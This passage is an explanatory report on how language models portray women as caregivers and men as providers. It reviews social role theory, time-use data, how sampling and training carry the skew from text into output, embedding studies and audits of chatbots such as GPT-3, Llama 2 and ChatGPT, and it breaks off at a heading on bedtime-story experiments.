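# Women as caregivers and men as providers in AI-generated text, and whether prompting or fine-tuning reduces the stereotype

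## The stereotype and how language models produce text

The caregiver-provider stereotype is the belief that women look after home and family and men earn the money. Two invented story sentences illustrate it: "Emma packed the lunchboxes and sat with the baby until he slept. David took one more call from the office, because the contract would pay for the new house." The stereotype appears when these roles recur in story after story, with women caring for children and men doing paid work, even though neither sentence is insulting and many real families spend their evenings this way.

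Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often portray women as caregivers and men as providers when people ask them for stories, character profiles or advice. Researchers have measured this pattern in several ways and tried to weaken it by rewording the request, training the model further, or checking the text before a reader sees it.

### Social role theory

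Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, argued that people infer what women and men are like from what they see them doing. Someone who keeps seeing women with small children will conclude that warmth, which childcare seems to require, is typical of women. This account, which psychologists call social role theory, concerns two groups of traits. Communion covers caring for and relating to others, and includes being kind, helpful, understanding and warm. Agency covers getting things done and leading, and includes being independent, competitive, self-confident and decisive.

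Eagly and Steffen tested the idea with 240 people approached in a coffee shop and a library at Purdue University. Each person read one description of an average woman or an average man and rated that character's traits on a five-point scale. Some descriptions said the character worked full-time, others said the character cared for a home and children and had no outside job, and the rest gave no occupation.

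| Description | Communion, woman | Communion, man | Agency, woman | Agency, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No occupation given | 3.81 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| Full-time employee | 3.31 | 3.39 | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| Homemaker | 4.22 | 4.11 | 3.02 | 2.90 |

The raters applied the familiar stereotype when the description gave no occupation. They also estimated a 57% chance that the woman had a full-time job and an 80% chance that the man did, so they seem to have assumed a role for each. When the description stated the role, most of the difference between the sexes disappeared. The raters judged a man at home with children to be about as warm and unassertive as a woman at home with children.

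Two results fit the theory less well. Raters saw employed women as more agentic than employed men. A belief that women have more choice about taking a job explained this reasonably well in later experiments in the same paper. Raters also saw the man with no stated occupation as less communal than the man with a job, although they thought he very probably had one. Eagly and Steffen also tested a rival explanation, that the stereotype comes from seeing women in junior posts and men in senior ones. Two experiments did not support it, because raters thought senior staff more agentic than junior staff but no less communal. The divide between home and job affected both groups of traits.

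*Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) tests the theory on a much wider sample than visitors to one American campus in the 1980s. In 2023, researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Bern repeated in 40 nations a Gallup poll that had covered 22 nations in 1995. In every nation and in both years, respondents rated men as the more agentic sex and women as the more communal. The belief that women are more communal was stronger where women's jobs were more concentrated in fields such as teaching. The theory predicts this, but a correlation across countries cannot rule out that the belief steers women into those jobs. As more women earned degrees, people came to rate the sexes as equally competent.

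### Who does the care and the paid work

The stereotype exaggerates a real difference between women and men. Worldwide, women and girls spend 2.5 times as many hours a day as men on unpaid domestic and care work, according to UN Women's *Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025). On UN Women's data hub, the ratio is above four in Northern Africa and Western Asia and about two in Europe and Northern America. In 2024, 46.4% of working-age women and 69.5% of men had paid employment. The gap is wider in management, where women held 30.5% of jobs in 2025, up from 26.9% ten years earlier, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

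The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) provides finer detail for the United States. About 6,100 people each described one day of 2025. The table gives average hours per day, including weekends. The figures for parents of young children cover all adults who live with a child under six.

| Activity | All women | All men | Women, child under 6 | Men, child under 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
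| Housework, cooking and upkeep | 2.38 | 1.58 | 2.33 | 1.46 |
| Care of children in the household | 0.48 | 0.24 | 2.56 | 1.53 |
| Paid work and related activities | 2.84 | 3.82 | 3.12 | 5.08 |

The columns for homes with a young child add up to 8.0 hours a day for women and 8.1 for men, but the mix of activities differs. Between an average woman and an average man from these homes, the woman does 38% of the paid work and the man does 37% of the childcare. So the women usually have jobs, and the men put the children to bed fairly often. The survey has no diaries from 30 September to 11 November because of a government shutdown. The Bureau could not say how much this affected the averages, but six missing weeks are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

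Women and men do not work equal total hours everywhere. The World Inequality Report found that women worldwide work 53 hours a week and men 43, counting both paid and unpaid work, according to Global Government Forum's *Women’s share of labour income ‘barely shifts’ in 35 years*.

### How a model writes a story

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

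Suppose the text so far reads "When the baby woke, the one who got up was" and, for simplicity, that only two names can come next. The model gives "Emma" a probability of 70% and "David" 30%. How often Emma gets up depends on how the software picks between them, a step called sampling. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, she gets up in about 70 stories out of 100. If it always takes the most likely name, she gets up in all 100. A setting called temperature, written *T*, allows results between these two. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 Emma's share becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Sampling can therefore turn a moderate skew in the model's probabilities into a strong one in the text, without any change to the model.

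The choice also affects the text that follows, because the model bases every later prediction on the text so far. Once it has written that Emma got up, it becomes more likely to write that she warms the milk than that she leaves for an early shift.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. If mothers get up for babies more often than fathers do in the training text, these adjustments lead the model to favour the mother in similar sentences, without anyone writing a rule about mothers.

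A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good answers. Preference training then rewards answers that people like. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to favour answers that the second model scores highly. Neither stage necessarily changes the stereotype. A rater comparing two bedtime stories can easily prefer the one in which Emma looks after the baby because it is the better story, since the pattern is only visible across many stories.

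The remedies act at different points in this process. A debiasing prompt adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes to the request, which changes the text the model predicts from but not the model's numerical weights. Targeted fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further to weaken a stereotype. Output filtering checks, selects or rewrites the finished text without changing the prompt or the weights.

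### Presence and role

This report treats presence and role separately. Presence means how often women or men appear as characters in generated text, and role means what a character has to do, such as childcare, housework or paid work.

How often women appear in a set of stories doesn't determine how stereotyped their roles are. A hundred stories could have fifty women and fifty men as main characters, with forty-five of the women at home with children and forty-five of the men at work. Another hundred could have eighty men and twenty women, with the same mix of jobs and domestic duties in each group. Women are scarce in the second set, but only the first shows the caregiver-provider stereotype. Anyone who looked for the stereotype by counting "she" and "he" would pick out the second set instead. The count could also mislead anyone testing a remedy, because a model asked for more women might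 add mostly mothers, which would make women's presence more equal but their roles more stereotyped.

Roles also need to be separated from traits. A story may have Emma run a law firm but dwell on how supportive she is to the junior staff. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) measured both roles and traits in career plans for fictional students in *Contaminated Collaboration*. They recorded which occupation each plan recommended and used a classifier, a program trained to label sentences, to mark each sentence as agentic or communal. A plan's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic, and the agency gap is the average score for men minus the average score for women.

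### Three yardsticks for bias

A difference between women and men in a batch of stories counts as "bias" only relative to some standard. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* that disciplines define bias differently.

The simplest standard is equal treatment, which means that changing a character's gender should, on average, change nothing else. Bai and colleagues apply a version of this standard when they ask models to divide two tasks between two people and treat an even split over many decisions as unbiased. Researchers can also compare the stories with real-world statistics, so that a model is biased if mothers in its stories have jobs less often than actual mothers do. They can also compare the stories with human-written text of the same kind to see whether the model stereotypes more than people do.

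Whether a story counts as biased depends on the standard used. Suppose a model is asked for a story about an American couple with a toddler and writes much the same one every time, in which the mother does a little over 60% of the childcare and a little under 40% of the paid work. The story is biased by the standard of equal treatment, because the workloads depend on which parent is the mother. It is accurate by the time-use figures for 2025. It is also less stereotyped than human writing if human authors, given the same request, nearly always keep the mother at home all day. If the couple lived in Cairo, the same story would understate the actual gap, since women in that region do over four times as much unpaid work as men.

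Hossain and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 800 career plans from biographies that differed only in name and pronouns, with an instruction to go by experience and skills and not by gender stereotypes. The agency gap was 0.019, too small to distinguish from chance. The model recommended jobs with a clear male majority, defined as those in which women hold fewer than 40% of positions, in 67.5% of plans for women and 67.5% of plans for men. The plans therefore meet the standard of equal treatment but do not match the workforce, where men hold most of these jobs. The agency gap was also smaller than in human writing. 40 undergraduates who wrote such plans without AI produced a gap of 0.117, though that figure is rough because there were so few essays.

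A model can meet the standard of equal treatment by giving everybody the conventionally male career. Using statistics as the standard requires choosing a country and year, and a model that matched the statistics perfectly would still show readers the division of labour from which, according to Eagly and Steffen, people learn the stereotype. Human-written text is a lenient standard wherever people stereotype heavily. The choice of standard matters most for judging remedies, because a method that brings women's and men's roles closer together can count as a success by equal treatment and, past a certain point, as a loss of accuracy by the statistics.

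## How the stereotype gets from training text into models

Several years before ChatGPT, researchers measured how written English connects women with family and men with work. They used word embeddings, a simpler kind of model than a chatbot, and their results describe the kind of text language models now learn from.

### Women, men and work in large text collections

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them. A program computes these numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "France" is close to "Italy". A researcher can therefore measure whether "nurse" is closer to "she" or to "he".

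*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a word embedding trained on Google News articles. Embeddings can solve analogies by subtraction because the difference between "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". In this embedding, the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" was about the same too. In a ranking of job titles from most female to most male, homemaker came first, ahead of nurse and receptionist, and nanny and housekeeper were in the top twelve. The twelve most male titles included captain, architect, financier and boss.

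An analogy depends on four words, and four other words might give a different impression. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, compared whole lists instead. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with the cosine, a measure of how similar two embeddings are. For each first name, the test computes

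*s*(name) = average cosine with eight career words − average cosine with eight family words

If the name "Amy" had an average similarity of 0.20 to the career words and 0.35 to the family words (invented figures), its score would be −0.15. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the average score of eight men's names minus the average score of eight women's names, divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen scores.

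In a word embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, men's names were more closely associated with career words and women's names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. A name's gender accounts for about 82% of the variation in the scores. The original test on 38,797 people gave an effect size of 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable because the original reflects variation between people and the embedding result reflects variation between names. The career words included "salary", "office" and "management", and the family words included "home", "children", "cousins" and "wedding". No word on the family list names a chore or any kind of childcare. The test therefore shows that women's names appear in the same kinds of contexts as family words, but it does not show that the text portrays women as caregivers.

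These associations change over time. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compares embeddings trained on American English from different decades of the twentieth century. On average, job titles were closer to men's words than to women's, but the gap shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered those jobs. The ten adjectives most associated with women in 1910 included "charming", "placid" and "dreamy". In 1990, "maternal" came first, and the ten also included "caring", "emotional" and "protective". Ten adjectives out of 230 are weak evidence, but they suggest that text can become more equal about jobs and still associate women with care.

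None of these measures covers what characters do in a story. In 2023 Isaza and colleagues found that the events involving female and male characters in fairy tales differed, as did their order, according to *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on such tales could learn typical sequences of events for each sex as well as typical words.

### Text is not a census

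Embeddings carry information about who does which job. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between women's share of the workforce and how strongly the embedding associated the job title with women. But the text may reflect what people believe about jobs more than who holds them. Garg and colleagues used American crowd workers' ratings of how strongly each job is stereotyped as a man's or a woman's. These ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's gender associations, while women's actual share of each job explained 41%. When a single regression included both, only the ratings clearly predicted those associations.

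Writers also tend to leave out what everybody assumes and mention what seems odd, which researchers call reporting bias. People will mention that a banana is blue, but seldom that it is yellow. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a simple count of word pairs would make nursing look like a man's job. Embeddings partly avoid this problem because they draw on all the words around "nurse", not just the adjective before it. In the Google News embedding, "nurse" was closer to the female words than to the male ones.

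Surprise may not explain why people write "male nurse", however. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, searched 119 billion words of Reddit and 3 billion of Wikipedia for gender adjectives attached to 37 job titles. If writers flag the unexpected, they should mention gender most often in jobs that one sex dominates. But how often they mentioned gender barely correlated with how far one sex dominated the job (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, the larger the share of women in a job, the more often writers added either "female" or "male" to its title, with correlations of about 0.5. This pattern was weak on Wikipedia.

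Reporting bias could make text understate or overstate how much childcare mothers do. People may not write about a mother's ordinary morning with her baby but may blog about a father's first day alone with his. However, novels and advice columns may show mothers as carers more often than real parents' diaries would justify. Evidence from job titles cannot show which effect is larger.

Text also differs from life in how often women appear. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied Dolma, an openly published collection of about three trillion tokens. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. Words for women outnumbered words for men in only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. So women are underrepresented in most jobs in Dolma, and homemaking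 is associated mainly with them.

### From repeated sentences to a finished story

To see how such a skew could reach a story, suppose a training collection contains 1,000 sentences in which a parent "stayed home with the baby", and 750 of them are about mothers.

In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so confident mistakes cost the most. If the model gives "mother" the probability *p*, and "father" is the only alternative, its average penalty over the 1,000 sentences is

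−0.75 ln *p* − 0.25 ln(1 − *p*)

This comes to 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.56 at *p* = 0.75 and 0.79 at *p* = 0.95, with its minimum at exactly *p* = 0.75. A model that learned these sentences perfectly would therefore reproduce the skew without softening or exaggerating it.

Real models learn from millions of related sentences, including ones about school runs, weddings and maternity leave. Psychologists describe a similar process in people. Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that people who repeatedly encounter a social group and an attribute together come to associate the two, whatever they consciously believe.

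As with Emma and David, the share of stories that put the mother at home then depends on the sampling rule:

| Sampling rule (invented example) | Stories with the mother at home |
|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 1 | 75% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 83% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 90% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

With the last rule, the fathers in a quarter of the training sentences have vanished from the stories.

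The first choice also affects the rest of the story. Suppose a story has four childcare scenes. If the model chose the parent independently for each scene at temperature 1, the mother would do all four in 0.75⁴, or 32%, of stories. If every story kept to its first choice, she would do all four in 75% of them. Her share of all the scenes is 75% in both cases, but in the consistent stories the parents never take turns. Once the mother is at home with the baby, the model is also more likely to place the father at work, so a skewed choice of caregiver can lead to a skewed choice of earner. This link between care and work is an inference from how models predict text, and none of the corpus studies above measured it.

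### Whether models only mirror their text

If models only reflected their training text, women's share of the output would match their share of the text on each topic. Thaler and colleagues could check this with OLMo 7B because its makers published both the model and Dolma, its pretraining data. They gave the base model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and recorded whether the continuation used only words for women or only words for men. Across the base model and two other versions, 23 prompts and four sampling settings, they collected over three million responses.

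The base model's output followed the data closely. Under every prompt and setting, it linked the same jobs to men as Dolma did. But it also increased the skew. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (only one sex appears), the average occupation scored 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the base model's text, which is roughly a change from a 75:25 split to an 85:15 split.

Some of the growth may come from the counting method, because Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in Dolma but whole responses in the output, and discarded every response that mentioned both sexes. Most of the growth was in the number of men, not in women doing care. Construction went from 0.37 to 0.43 and management from 0.30 to 0.35, while personal care and service stayed near an even split, at 0.08 in the data and 0.02 in the output. The model raised women's share most in cleaning and building maintenance. The evidence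 therefore supports the claim that pretraining data affects the sex of workers in a base model's text well. The model probably also exaggerates the pattern in the data, but this is less certain. The pattern changed with later training. Gadhia (2026) reports in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family, tends to assume women more often than US labour figures would suggest, except in heavily male jobs.

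Sampling settings made almost no difference to women's share in these tests, but this doesn't contradict the table above, because the settings were mild. One was a temperature of 0.7, and two others only cut off unlikely words, which would not affect a choice between "mother" at 75% and "father" at 25%. Thaler and colleagues did not test always choosing the most likely word. They also looked for a change in women's overall share, but stronger sampling can raise that share in female jobs and lower it in male ones, so the changes could offset each other.

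A model can also become more repetitive with no change in the sampling rule. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave successive versions of OLMo 3 a set of 4,442 requests with many acceptable answers. They repeated each request 30 times at a temperature of 0.6. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned version answered "Monarch" all 30 times. The base model gave the same answer at least 20 times out of 30 for 17.8% of the requests. That share rose to 35.8% after instruction tuning and 51.5% at the end of training.

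Vo and colleagues then placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Most of the repeated answers did not persist across these wordings. Those that did were mostly present from pretraining, and their share rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of requests. They were also harder to remove with further training. None of this concerned gender in particular. If "the mother stayed home" behaves like "Monarch", the preference would come from pretraining and persist when the request is reworded, but if it behaves like the less stable answers, different wording might be enough to remove it.

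In other comparisons, the output differed from the data without exaggerating its patterns. Ju and colleagues had Llama 2 70B rewrite Wikipedia articles from their titles and first 256 words. The articles' slight tendency to mention gender more often in women's jobs became weaker in the rewrites. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tested speech translation systems that must assign a gender to the terms they produce. None of them always gave a term the gender it most often had in the training data. Speech translation is very different from storytelling, but the result is evidence against a simple rule that frequency in the training text determines the output. However, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work on image datasets in which the trained models had a stronger gender bias than the data.

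### Changing the text and retraining the model

A correlation between Dolma and OLMo does not prove that the gendered sentences caused the gendered output. Proving this requires changing the text and retraining the model, which is too expensive with a large model. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made such changes and retrained small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Words referring to men made up 2.07% of this collection, and words referring to women made up 1.03%.

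For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed. In the invented example, this would turn 750 mothers and 250 fathers at home with the baby into 1,000 of each. The copies made the collection about 59% larger, so for comparison the researchers trained a second model on a version with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Both models were somewhat slower to learn the language. The gender-swapped text clearly lowered measured bias, while the random duplicates lowered it only a little. Repeating the gender-swapped training from four random starting points gave much the same result. With unaltered text, the bias appeared early in training, before the model had learned much of its grammar.

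This is the strongest evidence that the balance of sentences in the training text causes bias in the model. But balance was not the only cause. Removing toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the collection, also reduced bias, and did so more than removing the same number of harmless sentences.

The experiment provides less evidence about care and earning. Trhlik and colleagues averaged scores from two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Both cover race and religion as well as gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) show in *Blind Men and the Elephant* that StereoSet's gender items mostly concern personality, while those in CrowS-Pairs mostly concern behaviour, such as whether washing the dishes was a wife's duty or a husband's. Models' scores on the two sets of gender items agreed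 only weakly. The small models in the experiment were also built to fill gaps in sentences, not to write stories, so the effect of swapped sentences on who minds the baby in a bedtime story can only be inferred.

Finding the sentences responsible for the stereotype is even harder. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data for the source of 1,590 repeated answers and could connect only a small fraction to a specific example. A stereotype about mothers, spread over many ordinary sentences in the pretraining text, is probably no easier to trace. It is also unclear how the model's internal activity produces the stereotype. Muthukumarana and colleagues could detect in a small Llama model's internal activity whether a story was for a son or a daughter, but swapping that activity had no detectable effect on the story's agency or communion.

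## Audits of what chatbots write about women and men

In an audit, researchers collect stories or advice from a chatbot and describe any stereotypes they find. They don't need to see its training text or internal activity. Quicker tests, in which a model picks between two words or sentences, may be a poor substitute. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite work from 2025 that compared standard bias scores with measures taken from longer texts, including bedtime stories, and found no significant correlation.

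### Stories from GPT-3

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) audited GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. They took 2,154 main characters from 402 works of contemporary fiction. For each character, they picked ten sentences that included the character's name but no "he" or "she", and GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, producing about 108,000 stories. For comparison, they took the passages that followed the same sentences in the books.

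Software did all the coding. One program sorted characters by sex, counting a character as female if at least 75% of the pronouns were "she" or "her", and using titles and first names where there were no pronouns. Another program, called a topic model, found 50 groups of words that tend to occur together and estimated how much of each story belonged to each group. Lucy and Bamman then calculated, for each topic,

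difference = average share in stories with a female main character − average share in stories with a male one

The table shows the topics with the largest differences, in percentage points.

| Topic | Some of its words | All stories | Same opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | feel, want, time | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Family | baby, children, father, mom | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Appearance | hair, face, eyes | +0.7 | +0.6 |
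| Politics | government, president, country | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | soldiers, enemy, battle | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines | ship, pilot, computer | −0.8 | −0.4 |

These numbers are larger than they look, because with 50 topics the average topic makes up only 2% of the text. The last column covers 7,334 paired stories in which GPT-3 continued the same opening sentence once with a woman and once with a man. Half of the family difference remained in these pairs, so the opening sentences probably explain much of the other half. The pairs do not prove that a character's sex changed the plot, because GPT-3 chose the pronouns itself. It may sometimes have written "she" because the story had already turned to a baby.

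The family topic is also a loose measure of caregiving. A story in which a father puts his daughter to bed would count toward the family topic for female characters if the daughter is the main character. Lucy and Bamman therefore showed that GPT-3 placed women and girls in family stories more often, but not that they did the childcare in them.

When GPT-3 continued a story from a sentence about family, it stayed on that subject more if the main character was female, while it stayed on politics more if the character was male. Lucy and Bamman also scored the verbs and adjectives attached to each character for power, by measuring whether their embeddings were closer to those of words for strength and dominance or words for weakness and fear. Female characters scored lower. Opening sentences with powerful verbs hardly helped, and characters who were not male still scored lower after such openings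 than male characters did on average across all stories.

The topics that leaned towards one sex in GPT-3's stories generally leaned the same way in the human-written books, with a correlation of 0.84. Both also had more male characters than female ones, although some later models, such as OLMo 3, tend to assume characters are women. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares stories by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, with stories Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. Both described female protagonists more positively than male ones, but as less dominant and less intellectual, and with more attention to their looks. Lucy and Bamman, by contrast, had found that female characters usually scored higher on intellect, so the results on power and appearance are more reliable than those on intellect. Neither comparison suggests that the models introduced a stereotype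 that human fiction lacks.

### The UNESCO report on Llama 2

The claim that Llama 2 put women in domestic roles four times as often as men comes from *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (Van Niekerk et al., 2024), a report released in March 2024 by UNESCO and IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices. Van Niekerk and colleagues examined which words GPT-2, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 associated with each sex, how positively the models wrote about women and men, and how varied the text was for people of different genders and cultures.

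In tests of variety, researchers asked the models to "write a story" about different people. According to TechCentral.ie, the models with downloadable weights tended to give men jobs such as engineer, teacher and doctor, and often made women domestic servants, cooks and prostitutes. Typical words in Llama 2's stories about boys and men were "treasure", "woods", "sea", "adventurous", "decided" and "found", while those in its stories about women were "garden", "love", "felt", "gentle", "hair" and "husband".

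A ratio of four does not measure how common domestic roles were. A model that gave them to 4% of women and 1% of men would have the same ratio as one that gave them to 80% of women and 20% of men. The ratio also cannot be compared with the real gap in unpaid care work, which statisticians measure in hours.

Domestic roles also differ from unpaid care because a cook or a domestic servant earns a wage, so a count that includes these jobs partly measures which paid work women do. The typical words are more about romance and feelings than childcare, since neither "baby" nor "child" is among them. The report is fairly good evidence that Llama 2 wrote about women and men differently, but weaker evidence that it made women the carers and men the earners. GPT-3.5 was less biased than GPT-2 and Llama 2, according to NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO*.

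### Stories and advice from newer chatbots

Storytelling has since become an ordinary use of chatbots. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini has a tool that makes ten-page illustrated stories, which parents read to their children. The newer audits cover everyday products like this one.

*He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), an article in the South African newspaper *Daily Maverick*, describes a test of 112 story prompts on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. In the stories, men had plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and people to care for. This is closer to the caregiver-provider stereotype than Lucy and Bamman's topics are, because it concerns what characters do and want. Still, men's ambitions and hobbies don't show that they earn money or support anyone.

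The stories also followed racial patterns. The model gave a character called Nompilo Tshuma a home in a poor area and a family that had made sacrifices for her, while a character called Schalk had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. Because the names suggest different races as well as different sexes, this comparison cannot separate the effect of race from that of sex.

In *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) closely read stories by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that gender biases persisted, especially implicit ones. They based their prompts on Vladimir Propp's character types, such as the hero and the villain, and Gustav Freytag's account of how a plot rises and falls. In *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) grouped passages from generated stories by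 theme, because a model can pass tests for explicit bias and still have other biases.

Close reading suits this stereotype better than counting words. Suppose that in one story Emma turns down a promotion to look after her sick son, and in another David accepts one to pay for his son's treatment. Both stories involve a job and a sick child, so a topic model might hardly distinguish them. A human reader would see that Emma is the carer and David the provider. But a reader who knows the character's sex may also see the stereotype where it is absent, for example by describing a woman's tears as emotional and a man's as brave. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding names and pronouns and having two people code each story separately.

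Plan International, a children's rights organisation, asked ChatGPT 5.3 about careers, pay and health, according to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report. The testers used a private browser window so that earlier conversations would not affect the answers. ChatGPT suggested nursing or childcare to users who identified as girls, and medicine or firefighting to boys. It encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. For weight control, it more often recommended light exercise such as walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys, which the researchers said could strengthen the false belief that these illnesses mainly affect girls.

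The career advice only partly fits the stereotype, because ChatGPT directed girls towards paid caring work, and nothing in these results suggests that it told them to stay at home. Doctors also look after people, so the contrast between nursing and medicine has as much to do with pay and status as with care. The salary advice is more relevant to who provides, and an earlier test supports that finding. TNW (2025) reported that a chatbot given otherwise identical prompts advised a female applicant to ask for $280,000 and a male applicant to ask for $400,000. The gaps were widest in law and medicine, and almost disappeared in the social sciences.

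### How often, compared with what, and why

Audits show that the stereotype still occurs in text that ordinary users can get from current chatbots. Two groups of readers found gender biases in stories from ChatGPT and Claude, and Plan International found related differences in ChatGPT's advice. A few dozen clear cases are enough to show that the pattern occurs, but not to estimate how often.

If McKenna and Tshuma divided their 112 prompts equally among the four chatbots, each chatbot wrote 28 stories. If 14 of those stories were about women and 14 about men, and 8 of the women and 4 of the men looked after someone, twice as many women as men would be carers. But assigning the 12 caring roles at random would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in four. Combining the results from all four chatbots would give a firmer figure but could hide differences between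 them. For Plan International's test, Demokraatti gives examples of the advice but not the number of prompts or how often each kind of answer appeared. The project also surveyed about 100 young people on four continents, but that survey adds no data to the test of ChatGPT.

Generating more stories would reduce random error, but it would not make the prompts typical. Lucy and Bamman's 108,000 stories all began with sentences from published fiction, and few people write to a chatbot that way. A parent who asks for a story about a dragon may get one with no mother or father in it. Researchers would need a representative sample of real requests to find out how often users encounter the stereotype.

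Describing how a chatbot writes about women and men also doesn't establish which standard of bias its text fails. A difference between the two violates equal treatment, but judging whether the chatbot stereotypes more than people do requires human stories written from the same prompts. The comparisons with books and Reddit stories are therefore valuable, but they cover GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and newer chatbots may differ from human authors in other ways.

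The cause is even harder to establish, because an outside audit cannot separate the effects of a commercial chatbot's pretraining, later training, hidden company instructions and sampling settings. Changing only the gender in an otherwise identical request shows whether gender affects the answer, but not which part of the system produces the effect.

### Where UN Women's figures come from

In June 2026, UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* warned that language models keep linking women to the words "home", "family" and "children", and men to "business", "executive", "salary" and "career". It also said that about 20% of responses were sexist or misogynistic when models completed sentences that began with a person's gender. It named no source for either finding.

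All seven quoted words are on the lists in the Word Embedding Association Test, so the first finding is almost certainly about word associations rather than what characters do. Both findings probably come from the UNESCO report, which covered word associations and attitudes to women and men. If so, they describe models from 2023 or earlier, and the 20% figure is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

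Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads UN Women's work on digital technologies, attributed the bias to decades of text from a world in which "women were filed under home and family" (quoted by Carmo in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*). The studies of Dolma and the retrained small models partly support this explanation, but the UN Women figures are not a test of it.

The most widely repeated figure comes from a list of about 133 AI systems already known to be biased, of which 44% showed gender bias and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. It therefore doesn't estimate how many AI systems are biased. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* attributes the figure to Berkeley Haas, the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, who worked on the analysis,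 explain in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that they collected publicly known cases from 1988 onwards and found that 59 involved gender bias. Their examples include credit limits, face recognition, hiring software and translation, but no chatbot that writes stories. Business Standard's *AI's Missing Inclusivity* (2026) nevertheless presented the figure as the result of a UN Women study of 133 generative AI systems.

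## Experiments that change only the gender in the request

Matched prompts are identical except for one detail, such as "son" in place of "daughter". Without them, an audit may compare stories that differ in more than the characters' sex, such as those about Nompilo Tshuma and Schalk, whose names also suggest different races.

If two requests for a story differ only in the word that indicates gender, any difference between the stories comes from that word or from chance. Chance plays a part because a model that draws words at random will write different stories from the same prompt. Researchers therefore generate many stories from each version and compare the averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would produce, the changed word caused the difference. However, the word may convey more than gender. A first name also hints at a person's age, class and race.

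It also matters whose gender changes. Hossain and colleagues changed the gender of the student whose career the model was planning. In the bedtime-story experiments, researchers changed the gender of the child hearing the story, and sometimes that of the parent requesting it.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

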